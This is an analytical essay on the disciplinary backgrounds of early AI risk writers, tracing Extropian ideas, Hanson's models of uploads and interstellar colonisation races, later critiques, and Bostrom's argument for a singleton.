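# Disciplines missing from early AI risk thinking and what their absence cost

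## Who the early writers on AI risk were and what they had studied

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do very large and perhaps permanent harm to humanity. Mathematicians and computer scientists raised it from the 1950s onwards, but much of today's vocabulary comes from a small group who wrote between about 1990 and 2014, first on mailing lists and blogs and later from small institutes in California and Oxford. Most of them had studied computer science, physics, economics or analytic philosophy. Many knew each other through transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Its Extropian wing in the 1990s was also keen on free markets.

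Some critics of this literature argue that the field took on narrow assumptions because its early writers came from a narrow set of disciplines. They object mainly to the ideas that one power may come to control the future, that advanced civilisations expand without limit, and that competition punishes everything except efficiency. They argue that people trained to see the world as a set of optimisers would find these ideas natural, whereas an ecologist or a historian of institutions would have questioned them early on. But the group may have been less narrow than it looks from outside, or the assumptions may have come from somewhere else, such as science fiction or politics. The assumptions may also be correct, in which case adopting them did little harm.

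Four terms recur in the dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government or an AI system that nobody could resist. A future is *multipolar* if several powers or many AI systems coexist and none controls the rest. *Selection* is the process by which variants that copy or persist better become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. It can act on firms and computer programs as well as on animals. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. It is local if one project gets far ahead of the rest of the world, which is the most obvious route to a singleton run by a machine.

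### Three senses of "missing"

A discipline can be missing in three senses. The writers may have included nobody trained in it, which we can mostly check from their biographies. They may not have used its concepts, whatever their training, which we can check only by reading their arguments. Or they may have used its concepts without its findings. For example, they reason about selection but ignore what biologists have learned about the conditions under which competitors coexist.

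One of these can be present without the others. A physicist can read Darwin, and a sociologist can sit on every committee of a movement without changing how its members think about machines. The use of a discipline's concepts without its findings is the hardest of the three to spot, because the text appears to draw on the discipline.

### The writers

The table lists ten of the main early writers in order of their first relevant work, together with James Hughes, a sociologist active in organised transhumanism.

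| Writer | Training | First relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | Mathematics (PhD, Cambridge); worked as a statistician | "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", 1965 |
| Eric Drexler | Engineering; molecular nanotechnology (PhD, MIT) | *Engines of Creation*, 1986 |
| Hans Moravec | Computer science (PhD, Stanford); robotics | *Mind Children*, 1988 |
| Max More | Philosophy, politics and economics (Oxford); philosophy (PhD, Southern California) | Co-founded the magazine *Extropy*, 1988 |
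| Vernor Vinge | Mathematics (PhD, San Diego); taught computer science | "The Coming Technological Singularity", 1993 |
| Robin Hanson | Physics and philosophy of science (Chicago); social science (PhD, Caltech) | "If Uploads Come First", 1994 |
| Nick Bostrom | Computational neuroscience (MSc, King's College London); philosophy (PhD, LSE) | "How Long Before Superintelligence?", 1998 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No degree; self-taught | *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 |
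| James Hughes | Sociology (PhD, Chicago) | *Citizen Cyborg*, 2004 |
| Steve Omohundro | Physics (PhD, Berkeley); then computer science | "The Basic AI Drives", 2008 |
| Carl Shulman | Philosophy (Harvard); studied law | "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", 2009 |

Nobody in the table holds a degree in biology, ecology, anthropology or history, so that part of the criticism holds up. But any list of eleven names reflects somebody's choice, and a different list might weaken that conclusion. One check is the field's own account of its ancestry. *History of AI Risk Thought*, a short chronology by pedrochaves on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, also consists of mathematicians and computer people from Turing onward, running through Good, Marvin Minsky, Moravec and Vinge to the Extropian mailing list and Yudkowsky. Yet it begins in 1863 with an evolutionary argument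 by the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in "Darwin Among the Machines" that machines might replace humans as the dominant agents on Earth.

Social science is a less clear case than biology, because Hanson had a doctorate in it. Before receiving that doctorate from Caltech in 1997, Hanson earned two master's degrees from Chicago in 1984 and then spent nine years researching artificial intelligence, Bayesian statistics and hypertext publishing at Lockheed and NASA, according to the speakers' biographies for the *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Hanson's fields include formal political theory, which studies voting and bargaining with mathematical models. The early literature therefore included a trained social scientist from 1994, but one who came to social science from physics and computing and worked in the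 branch most like them. Nobody in the table, except possibly Hughes, came from the branches that involve fieldwork, archival history or the close study of organisations.

Bostrom's background is broader than the label "analytic philosopher" suggests. Bostrom's *CV* lists astrophysics and general relativity at King's College London, the thesis in computational neuroscience, and two years after the doctorate as a lecturer at Yale's Institution for Social and Policy Studies. A job title is weak evidence, but Bostrom at least worked among social scientists while developing the ideas that this literature later took for granted.

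Hughes is the real exception. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, according to the online magazine Edge. Hughes was its executive director from 2004 to 2006, according to a profile by the broadcaster Closer To Truth. Hughes's *CV* lists a 1994 course at the University of Chicago called "Social Ecology and Evolutionism". A sociologist who had taught social evolution therefore ran the main transhumanist organisation in the middle of the period at issue, so the discipline did have a representative. Machine takeover, however, is not the main concern of Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg*, which is about redesigned people and their place in politics and argues that democratic societies must respond to human enhancement.

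### The readers

Surveys of LessWrong's readers provide more evidence. Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, in 2009. It grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog where he and Hanson had both been writing since 2006. Scott Alexander, a regular contributor to LessWrong, surveyed its readers in 2009, 2011 and 2012 and received 166, 1,090 and 1,195 responses.

Critics might seize on the 45% of readers whom Alexander reported as libertarians in *Survey Results* (2009), the earliest of these surveys. Liberals were second at 38%. In *2011 Survey Results* (2011), liberals led with 34.5%, followed by libertarians at 32% and socialists at 27%. The libertarian share was 30% in 2012.

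Part of the fall in the libertarian share, from 45% in 2009 to 32% in 2011, comes from a change in who was counted. Alexander based the 45% on the 138 people whose political answers fitted a category, while the 32% is a share of all respondents. The share fell from 37% to 32% if everyone is counted in both years, and from 45% to about 33% if only people with a classifiable answer are counted. By either count, libertarians were a minority on LessWrong, though far more common there than in any national electorate. Liberals and socialists together made up 61% of the 2011 sample.

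The earliest readers may have been the most libertarian. A commenter reanalysed 822 of the 2011 responses and found that people who had been in the community longer were more likely to be libertarians. Politics was not significantly related to a reader's score on the site or to how much of Yudkowsky's writing they had read. The commenter guessed that veterans had come from *Overcoming Bias*, a fairly libertarian blog, and that later growth had brought in more people from outside the United States.

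The surveys are more one-sided on professions. In 2011, 366 respondents, about a third, were computer scientists, while 63 were in the social sciences and five in medicine. Alexander used a more detailed list in 2012, when 29% of respondents worked in practical computing, 6.1% in academic computer science and 3.3% in AI, or 38% in all. Mathematics accounted for 9.2%, finance and economics for 5.5%, psychology for 2.1%, and the remaining social sciences together for 2.0%, or 24 people. The published list has no line for biology, so any biologists must be among the 1.7% in "other hard science" or the 10.4% in "other".

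The surveys show what audience an author could expect, and hence which objections were likely to turn up in the comments. Hundreds of readers might have caught an essay's mistake in probability theory, but perhaps only two dozen might have caught one about how bureaucracies behave. The surveys do not reveal what the authors themselves thought. Respondents chose to take part, and many had never written anything on the site. In 2011 Alexander could show that 519 of the 1,090 had posted, and in 2012 nearly half described themselves as lurkers. The surveys also come late, and a sample of readers from 2009 is poor evidence about a mailing list from 1993.

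The readers' politics did not determine their views on AI either. In the 2009 survey, the most libertarian of the three, 114 people had an opinion on the Singularity, the expected upheaval when machines surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky's version was preferred by 85 of them, and that of the economist Hanson by 29. If free-market sympathies had driven beliefs about AI, more of them might have preferred Hanson's version.

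The suspicion that training was the problem is as old as the surveys. A commenter on the 2009 results, who thought most readers were in computing or engineering, worried that such people are unusually prone to junk science. The commenter suggested that engineers work all day with designed systems, where a little evidence is enough to reconstruct the whole design, and that this habit misleads them about things nobody designed. This idea is more specific than the general complaint about narrowness and easier to test, since it predicts errors mainly about undesigned things such as ecosystems, markets and institutions. The commenter offered it as a hunch, with two half-remembered examples of eminent scientists who had gone wrong outside their own fields.

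### The experts of 2008

A sample of authors would be better evidence than a sample of readers, and Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, provide something close to one. Milan Cirkovic is an astrophysicist. The volume has 22 chapters on dangers from supervolcanoes to nuclear terrorism, and it ends with biographies of 26 people, including both editors and Martin Rees, the cosmologist who wrote the foreword. Sorted by training and main occupation, they come out like this:

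| Field | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Physics and astronomy, including climate physics | 9 |
| Security and arms control | 3 |
| Economics | 2 |
| Medicine and molecular biology | 2 |
| Evolutionary biology | 1 |
| Sociology | 1 |
| Philosophy, law, geology, systems engineering, computer science | 1 each |
| Insurance, technology management, AI research without a degree | 1 each |

A few of these classifications are judgement calls. One of the nine physicists, Christopher Chyba, is also a professor of international affairs, and the geologist, Michael Rampino, teaches in a biology programme.

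Many of the contributors are physicists because the book covers asteroids, supernovae and climate. Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on artificial intelligence and another on cognitive biases. Hanson wrote on social collapse, and the economist Bryan Caplan on the danger of a lasting totalitarian state. Richard Posner, a judge best known for applying economics to law, wrote the chapter on public policy. The editors gave three of the book's broadest questions about society to people who reason as economists. Hughes, the sociologist, wrote about millennialism, the expectation of a sudden and total transformation of the world, and treated belief in the Singularity as a modern case of it. His chapter brought sociology into the book's discussion of AI, but it studied the people making predictions rather than the effects of AI on institutions.

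The evolutionary biologist was Christopher Wills, a population geneticist from San Diego, and this case shows how the three senses of "missing" differ. Wills had recently been studying how tropical forests maintain their diversity and why one species does not crowd out the others. That question bears directly on whether many competing AI systems would continue to coexist. The chapter Wills contributed deals with human evolution, the species people depend on, climate change and the colonisation of new environments. It also covers balancing selection, which keeps several variants in a population instead of letting one win. The index lists two pages for that term, both in Wills's chapter, and the chapter on AI begins some 250 pages later. The 2008 book therefore contained the person, the concept and the findings as well as the argument about AI, but nobody connected them.

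The book makes the field look broader than it was. Its two editors invited a wide range of contributors because it covers a wide range of disasters, but only one of them wrote about AI itself.

### Beard and Torres's three waves

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) is the fullest history of the wider study of existential risk, and covers it up to 2020. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. SJ Beard and Émile Torres divide the field into three waves, but warn that these are not tight social groups, that many scholars have moved between them, and that no wave replaced the one before.

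They date the first wave to a paper Bostrom published in 2002. In their account, it rested on transhumanism and on total utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should maximise total well-being, including by creating more happy people. Its method was to sort risks by their primary cause, trace the steps from that cause to catastrophe, and look for a way to interrupt them. The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that grew up after 2009 around the question of how to do the most good. It brought in a great deal of money and talent, along with a preference for expected-value calculations and subjective probabilities. The movement prioritised problems that were important, neglected and tractable, which pushed many people towards AI.

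The third wave took shape in the 2010s, as researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy became involved. They argue that a fragile civilisation can collapse after quite a small shock, so they focus less on the hazard that starts a catastrophe and more on why a society is vulnerable and exposed to it. Beard and Torres's main example is a framework for classifying global catastrophes, published by a group at Cambridge in 2018. Its six authors included an ecologist, a conservation biologist, a geneticist and a specialist in disaster law, a very different mix of backgrounds from those in the table of early AI writers.

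Beard and Torres conclude that the first wave's commitments led its members to study mainly a small number of technological risks, and limited whom they could work with because few outsiders shared their goals. They want researchers with more varied academic backgrounds. Beard and Torres are also parties to the dispute. Torres is a prominent critic of transhumanism and longtermism, and the chapter places Torres's own work on dangerous individuals and groups in the third wave. Beard works at the Cambridge centre that produced the 2018 framework. Their history is well informed, but it presents their own side as the most recent and as correcting the others.

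The claim that the first wave was preoccupied with a few technologies is hard to reconcile with a book from 2008. Bostrom, the central figure of that wave, co-edited the book, and it has chapters on climate change, plagues, nuclear war and tyranny, although the claim does fit its AI chapter taken alone.

Beard and Torres's account also differs from the claim about disciplines because it attributes the narrowing mainly to values, to what the early writers wanted the future to contain. A person trained in any discipline could have held or rejected those values. The two explanations are difficult to separate because the same few people brought both the values and the training. The chapter contains one useful comparison, in its pages on the decades before 2002. The scientists who warned of global catastrophe after the Second World War included the geneticist Hermann Muller, the marine biologist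 Rachel Carson, and Paul and Anne Ehrlich, who trained as biologists and worked on population. Biologists had been prominent in thinking about the end of civilisation for half a century, but they were scarce in the part of it that dealt with AI, which grew out of computing and transhumanism.

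## The 1990s: free markets, uploads and expansion without limit

The Extropians were a small transhumanist movement based mainly in California. Two of the disputed assumptions appeared in their magazine and on their mailing list in the 1990s: that expansion could continue without limit, and that competition penalises everything except efficiency. The idea of a single controlling power conflicted with their politics.

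Max More and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, printed 50 copies of the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988. According to *The Extropian Creed* (2000), a critical essay on the movement by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a mailing list followed in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. More defined "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy, to cover intelligence, vitality, opportunity and growth. More and Bell also founded the non-profit Extropy Institute, which its board closed in 2006, declaring its mission essentially complete.

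The institute was tiny. In *Up, up and away*, the journalist Jim McClellan (1995) put it at about 360 paid members, with another 500 people reading the list, and named Hanson as the chief thinker in its magazine. But *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable archive of some 130,000 messages by 2,000 authors, names Bostrom, Drexler, Hanson and Yudkowsky among the list's members. With More, they make up five of the eleven people in the table of early writers. Wei Dai, Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, now better known for their part in the prehistory of Bitcoin, were also on the list. Membership does not prove agreement, and people on the list argued constantly.

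### Growth without a brake

More wrote a list of the movement's shared attitudes and kept revising it. Version 2.5, recorded in the Christian Transhumanism wiki's *Principles of Extropy*, had five principles with the initials "BEST DO IT SO": Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Spontaneous order is social order that arises from many separate choices without a designer, as in a market.

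The first and last principles on that list depended on each other. Version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defined Boundless Expansion to include an unlimited lifespan, the removal of political and biological limits, and endless expansion into the universe. More relied on the price system to answer the objection that resources run out. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, find substitutes and invent alternatives, and nobody has to restrain growth. Migration into space would then add vastly more energy and materials.

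More drew on biology, listing evolution and the self-regulation of ecosystems as examples of spontaneous order and recommending the study of animal behaviour alongside game theory. The first ten books on the reading list included Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* and *The Ultimate Resource* by the economist Julian Simon, who held that human ingenuity keeps resources from running out. An ecologist would have pointed out that populations in self-regulating ecosystems usually stop growing, but the list included no ecologists, and More mentioned natural limits to growth mainly as an error of "apocalyptic environmentalism".

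Max More hoped that society would move away from both authoritarianism and democracy, towards a system of power distributed among many autonomous agents. This is close to the opposite of a singleton, or single controlling power. Later writers who expected or wanted a singleton did not get the idea from the Extropian principles.

More (1998) later renamed the expansion principle, changing Boundless Expansion to Perpetual Progress in a circulated draft of *Extropian Principles 3.0*. The draft had seven principles instead of five. A member complained in *v2.5 vs v3.0* about losing a phrase they had been chanting for years. More told the list in October 2000 that many people had taken the old name to mean growth for growth's sake, a "pave over the universe" image. The new version still contained, word for word, the sentence about expanding into the universe and advancing without end.

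### "Order Without Orderers"

*Order Without Orderers* (More, 1991) argues at length for spontaneous order, drawing on Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that those who have it could not put it into words even if they wanted to. Prices get around this difficulty by carrying the relevant information to the people who need it, whereas a planner's statistics are out of date by the time they are collected.

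More then extended the argument beyond economics. He held that genes, languages, brains, neural networks and computer programs bidding for memory all produce order from local rules, without central control. He compared socialists to people who believe in a divine creator, since both, in his view, see complex order and assume a designer. His practical conclusions included abolishing the US Food and Drug Administration and leaving experiments in self-modification to individuals. At the end of the essay, he argued that Boundless Expansion, the unlimited growth of knowledge and ability, would need spontaneous order as its framework.

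The analogy between markets and evolution is weaker than More made it look. By his own account, a market works only while people respect each other's property, and it breaks down if there is too much theft and coercion. Natural selection has no such requirement, and it produces parasites and predators as well as flowers. More knew that undesigned order can be bad. He told the list in 1996 that a spontaneous order doesn't have to be desirable to meet the definition, and that planned orders have a major place too. But he resisted counting governments as examples, arguing that brutality and false beliefs had helped to create them. Peter McCluskey, another member, replied in August 1996 that he could not see why random circumstances and false beliefs should be inconsistent with spontaneous order. His objection identified a real difficulty, because excluding war and conquest as ways of producing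 spontaneous order makes it much easier to believe that spontaneous orders are benign.

Goertzel attacked the politics more directly. He was only loosely an insider. He knew several leading Extropians, had been close to one of them, the software designer Sasha Chislenko, and had tried the mailing list for its free 30 days. Goertzel thought the movement's distinctive feature was its combination of technological optimism and libertarianism, and that the two had no logical connection. He had once suggested to the list that compassion might be an ethical universal and that not all human interaction is economic. By his account, he received some hostile replies and some refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, and then everyone returned to the earlier discussion.

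Goertzel also quoted a 1993 interview in which Moravec dismissed the social and economic consequences of robots as largely irrelevant, because robots would leave humans behind like the second stage of a rocket. Goertzel allowed that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but a writer who takes that view has little reason to consult a sociologist. Much of the essay is a memoir of Chislenko, who had killed himself that year, and it is better evidence of the movement's tone than of how many members shared a given opinion. Later events, however, favour Goertzel's view that the two halves were separable, since the interest in superhuman AI survived on LessWrong, where libertarians were a minority.

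### Uploads and the price of labour

An upload, or brain emulation, is a human mind copied into a computer. In *If Uploads Come First*, published in *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to make uploads before learning to build human-level AI. He focused on the labour market, whereas most earlier speculation had focused on immortality and personal identity.

Suppose an upload costs a dollar an hour to run and can earn ten. People can then profit by making more copies, which compete for work and push the wage down until it barely covers the dollar of running costs, the upload's equivalent of subsistence. Biological humans need about twenty years to raise a new worker, which gives economic growth a chance to outrun the supply of labour. A computer might make a new upload in minutes, so wages would drop to subsistence.

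Uploads would be selected for temperament. Some people would refuse to be copied, or would rather not exist than work long hours for bare upkeep. Those who accepted would soon make up nearly all the population. Hanson concluded that Darwinian evolution of human values could again become a powerful force, and that most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short. Total wealth would still rise, so in *If Uploads Come First* he advised accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, rather than trying to delay or segregate them. He later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*.

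An ecologist would recognise most of this. Carrying capacity is the largest population that an environment can support indefinitely, and growth is density-dependent when it slows as a population becomes crowded. Falling wages limit the population in Hanson's scenario as hunger limits an animal population. Hanson got this idea from Malthus by way of economics, so the early literature did consider limits to population. Hanson says less about institutions. His advice to tax uploads assumes a government able to tax a population that can multiply in an afternoon, and a government with that power might also limit the copying.

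### Burning the cosmic commons

Four years later Hanson applied selection to space colonization in a paper. Its title refers to the "cosmic commons", his name for unclaimed resources in space that rival colonists could use up in a race. He announced the paper to the Extropians' list on 17 March 1998, and thanked Bostrom, Dai, Finney and Szabo in the acknowledgements of the July version.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) complained that astronomers applied careful physics to the search for alien life but relied on intuition to guess how alien societies would behave. He proposed using formal economics instead. He acknowledged a few exceptions, including earlier work by the anthropologist Ben Finney and by the sociologist William Bainbridge, who had simulated cultural drift among interstellar colonies in 1984.

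In the model, space is a desert dotted with oases, such as stars. A seed, which is a craft able to start a colony, lands at an oasis and turns local materials into equipment. The colony later launches new seeds towards oases further out, many of which never arrive because of dust, radiation or breakdowns. All colonies have the same technology, which has stopped improving. Whoever lands first at an empty oasis keeps it, because the claimants travel at a large fraction of the speed of light and no authority could reach them in time to enforce property rights.

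Colonists differ in how long they wait between hops, how fast they fly and how far they go, and their descendants tend to inherit these habits. The speed of a line of colonists is the length of each hop divided by the total time spent waiting and flying for that hop. The table compares two lines that differ only in how long they wait.

| | Patient line | Impatient line |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each hop | 10 light years | 10 light years |
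| Flight time at a tenth of light speed | 100 years | 100 years |
| Wait before the next launch | 100 years | 50 years |
| Average speed, as a share of light speed | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| Generations in 100,000 years | 500 | about 667 |
| Distance reached in 100,000 years | 5,000 light years | about 6,700 light years |

The patient may be happier or wiser, and they may outnumber the impatient back home, but the impatient already own every new oasis.

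A colony that leaves too early cannot build enough seeds to keep its line going. Suppose nine in ten seeds die in flight. A colony that launches 20 seeds will plant two new colonies on average, so its descendants can leave sooner and still maintain their numbers. A colony that launches ten will plant one on average, and if each colony launches only eight, the line will die out. Hanson defines *G* as the number of seeds a colony can launch divided by the number needed for one to survive. Selection favors the fastest strategy for which *G* is at least 1. At the very front, *G* equals 1, so an average of one seed per colony survives, whether the colony launches ten or ten trillion.

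This produces extraordinary waste. If the risk of loss is constant along the route, a colony that needs a trillion plain seeds to get one through would need only a million seeds that were twice as hard, or a thousand that were four times as hard. Colonists would use almost any amount of resources to make such an improvement, and they would not care what happened to the oasis after the launch. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. A wave of aliens might have passed through our part of the galaxy and left the Solar System as one of the few places untouched. Astronomers could test this by looking for a wall of activity far away and rubbish nearby.

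Hanson's paper reads almost as a rebuttal of More's essay. More had said that a market needs property rights. Hanson modeled free competition without them, and the result was a race that strips the galaxy of its resources. Bostrom soon cited the model as a reason to want a singleton.

Hanson gave a plainer version ten years later in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) and acknowledged how much he had assumed. He put the chance that all his assumptions would apply to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years at 5% or more. He also identified a period in which coordination could still prevent the race. While the economy around Earth is growing fast, it can send richer and better-equipped forces after any colonists who break the rules. That period ends once growth slows and enough varied colonists are too far away to catch.

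Hanson said he was assuming away economies of scale between oases, although he noted that they had recently helped people well behind a frontier compete very well with frontier settlers. An economic historian might have started from that fact. Hanson also expected something like parasites and predators to live off the colonisation process, but he left out so complex an ecology as "well beyond the scope of this chapter".

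### Do limits to growth stop the wave?

The ecological objection is older than Hanson's model, and Hanson quoted it at length. In 1984 the astronomer Michael Papagiannis had argued that limits to growth would act as a kind of natural selection on civilisations. Those that gave up material growth would survive, and the galaxy would fill with stable, highly ethical societies. In 1981 William Newman and Carl Sagan had assumed zero population growth, which makes any expansion very slow. They later added that civilisations devoted to aggression would destroy themselves with their own weapons, leaving only those least inclined to conquer.

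Jacob Haqq-Misra, an astrobiologist, and Seth Baum, a geographer, developed the point in 2009 in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. The paradox is that we see no aliens even though the universe is old and vast. They questioned the underlying assumption that civilisations keep growing fast. On Earth, societies that outgrow their resources have to slow down or collapse, and the same may hold across a galaxy. If so, we may see no aliens because fast-growing civilisations have collapsed and any slow-growing ones have not reached us.

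The usual reply is that one expanding lineage is enough, because if 99 civilisations in 100 choose a steady state, the hundredth still settles the galaxy. Sagan and Newman saw this problem, so they required restraint from practically every state and individual within a surviving civilisation, which is a lot to ask of any society for a million years.

Carrying capacity also slows a moving front less than one might expect. In the standard equation for a spreading population, which the geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1937 for the spread of an advantageous gene, the front moves at 2√(*rD*), where *r* is the growth rate in uncrowded territory and *D* measures how readily individuals disperse. The formula omits carrying capacity, which determines how full each place eventually gets, because the speed depends on the few pioneers at the edge, who are not crowded. Equations in which individuals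 move only when crowded give slower fronts. Hanson objected that such models fix the link between crowding and emigration in advance, although colonists could choose to leave early.

Field biology also gives Hanson some support. Cane toads have been spreading across northern Australia since the 1930s, and in 2006 Ben Phillips and colleagues reported that toads at the invasion front had longer legs and moved faster than those in areas the toads had long occupied. The invasion had sped up about fivefold. A biologist in the 1998 discussion might have strengthened the model with evidence of this kind.

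So the sustainability argument depends on when the collapse comes. Hanson's colonists can ruin an oasis and still win, provided the seeds have left. Collapse stops the wave only if it strikes before launch, which is most plausible on the home planet, where a civilisation must survive its own growth long enough to build the first seeds. Haqq-Misra and Baum have a good case there, but it weakens with every system colonised.

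### How many generations does selection get?

More damaging criticism came from people who accepted Hanson's framework and looked at the quantities. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that good values would barely slow colonists. He imagined two rival civilisations: Locusts, who care only about spreading, and Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can spread as fast as possible at first and turn to happiness only when there is nothing left to claim. Their probes must carry extra instructions, but these add very little to the navigation data and engineering knowledge that any probe needs. If the extra weight slows them by one part in a trillion, they fall a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of ten billion light years, which is far less than the gap that chance differences in the terrain would create.

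Shulman added that the race cannot go on forever, because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light years out of reach. Computers can also check copies against each other and correct errors, so a probe's goals need not mutate as genes do. Hanson had conceded part of this in 2008, when he allowed that colonists could leave a few settlers behind without losing much speed. These settlers could fill the region behind the front and defend it against invaders, making it lively and full instead of dead and empty. Selection acts only weakly on what such settlers do there. So even Hanson saw the burnt-out wasteland he described in 1998 as one possible outcome among several. Shulman's argument requires colonists who can commit their distant descendants to a plan, which is easier to imagine for software than for people.

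Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, questioned Hanson's assumption that colonists travel in short hops. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) pointed out that short hops mean many generations, 500 or more for the lines in the table above, which gives selection time to work. He and Stuart Armstrong had earlier described a civilisation that sends probes straight to every reachable galaxy. Such an expansion takes very few generations, so the values in charge at launch are probably those that arrive. Hanson had ruled this out by assuming that his seeds cannot reliably travel a million light years in one voyage. Whether evolution will shape the far future therefore depends partly on how well probes can survive dust on long voyages.

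Sandberg also found that a group can arrive sooner by gathering resources before it sets out for its target. In one of his examples, a group burns 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a target 200 light years away in 240 years. Its rival has less fuel and would need 361 years to get there directly, but can arrive in 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. Fewer than seven years of gathering is too little, and more than forty gives the first group too great a head start. The first group could do the same, so competition still uses up nearby resources. But the amount needed for top speed is tiny compared with what lies within reach, and Sandberg concluded that settlement need not waste much. He warned, however, that colonists who are far enough apart cannot enforce agreements, so bad rules, or no rules, at the time of departure could still lead to enormous losses.

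### Would the colonies fight?

Neither Shulman nor Sandberg asked whether colonies would go to war, which is the first thing a scholar of international relations might ask. The political scientist Daniel Deudney asked it in *Dark Skies* (2020), his case against large-scale expansion into space. Émile Torres drew on Deudney's work before the book came out and summarised the resulting argument in *Nautilus* magazine in 2018.

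Torres argued that colonists on different worlds would change through natural selection and, much faster, by modifying themselves, until they could hardly understand one another. They would stop trusting one another and fall into a security dilemma, in which each side arms for defence, the other takes this for preparation to attack, and both end up less safe even if both want peace. States keep order on Earth by holding a monopoly of force, but a message sent in 2018 to Gliese 581 d, a planet about 20 light years away, would arrive in 2038, and no police force can work with such delays. Deterrence would also be weak, since a victim might never learn which of its countless neighbours had attacked. Torres concluded that colonising space could make human extinction more likely.

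Milan Cirkovic, Bostrom's co-editor on *Global Catastrophic Risks*, replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He accused Torres of treating Mars and distant galaxies alike, although a communication delay of minutes or hours within the Solar System hardly matters to a government. He also thought defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. An attacker must carry everything it needs across interstellar space, the defenders can destroy whatever it came for, and billions of undefended stars offer the same resources with less trouble. Cirkovic argued that divergence would happen on Earth anyway, where enemies are within easy reach, so anyone who fears diversity enough to forbid colonies should also suppress it at home, a conclusion he found repugnant.

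The point about plunder is strong, and Hanson and Sandberg both assume something similar. It is weaker against attacks driven by fear, because a species that strikes first out of fear is not after its neighbour's resources. Hanson also thought that weapons able to destroy a distant oasis might be feasible even where conquest was not. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether defence can protect a colony from destruction as well as from capture, which nobody knows.

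Cirkovic also attacked the assumption of expansion, although he favours colonising space. He wrote that filling every niche is a consequence of natural selection, not an intrinsic property of life or intelligence, and cited Hanson's 1998 paper as an example of the mistake. Beings who design their own successors would, in his view, leave that inheritance behind. But a few pages later he argued that an agent bent on making spaceships would outbreed one bent on making paperclips and fill the universe with its values. This is still natural selection, even though it doesn't involve genes. Hanson's model doesn't require genes either, only habits that differ between colonies and persist in their descendants.

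### Grabby aliens

Hanson had meanwhile debated Yudkowsky over whether AI would take off suddenly. He returned to expansion in 2021, when he and three colleagues published a model of "grabby" aliens, civilisations that spread at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. If intelligent life has to pass through several very improbable evolutionary steps, most of it should appear long after today, on planets around small stars that will burn for trillions of years. Grabby aliens would explain our early arrival, because they will have left no room for civilisations to arise that late. Hanson and his colleagues estimated that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the volume of the universe, and that we might meet one 200 million to two billion years from now.

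The new model leads to the opposite conclusion about the quiet sky. In the 1998 paper, a wave of colonists could have passed us and left little trace, but grabby aliens change whatever they reach, so the silence means that they have not yet arrived. The new model also leaves out selection among colonists, which was central to the earlier paper. Hanson and his colleagues assume that some civilisations expand, and they then work out what follows for everybody else. Their estimates rest on slight evidence: the date at which we appeared, the history of life on one planet and the absence of anything odd in the sky. Civilisations that live within their limits can also exist in the model, but they do not affect who ends up with the space.

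## 2000 to 2006: the singleton as the answer to runaway evolution

Within months of Hanson's paper on the cosmic commons, Bostrom proposed a remedy for the race it described. In September 1998 he told the Extropians' list that a singleton is a power with no external competition, constrained only by physics and its own standards. In November he added that Hanson's race could not happen under a singleton, because the race would be wasteful on a global scale. Many people on the list prized spontaneous order, and Bostrom assured them that a singleton could contain many independent minds, or even a "tooth-and-claw ecology".

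Bostrom circulated a draft of the full argument in May 2001 and printed an eleven-step outline of it as an appendix to *Existential Risks* (2002). The finished version was *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004). Its case for a singleton rests on natural selection, which is evidence against the view that early writers on AI risk ignored evolution.

### From selection to world order

Bostrom was attacking what he called the Panglossian view. On this view, evolution has produced minds, language and prosperity, so it will probably go on leading somewhere good. His argument against it, and for a singleton, has seven steps:

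1. Past progress is weak evidence that evolution leads to things people value.
2. Once people can copy minds, slow human reproduction will no longer hold selection back.
3. The variants that win may be unconscious, or may do nothing for its own sake.
4. Nobody can reliably prevent such variants from arising.
5. The remaining remedy is to change the fitness function, meaning the conditions that decide which variants multiply, so that valued ways of life do well.
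6. A country or group that does this alone will fall behind rivals that do not.
7. Therefore only a singleton could do it and last.

Bostrom's conclusion is conditional. He saw no strong reason to believe either that evolution would go wrong by default or that it wouldn't.

He distrusted the record of progress because only survivors can look back on one. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it begins, before it produces intelligent observers. Every observer would still live on one of the lucky planets and see a long history of progress.

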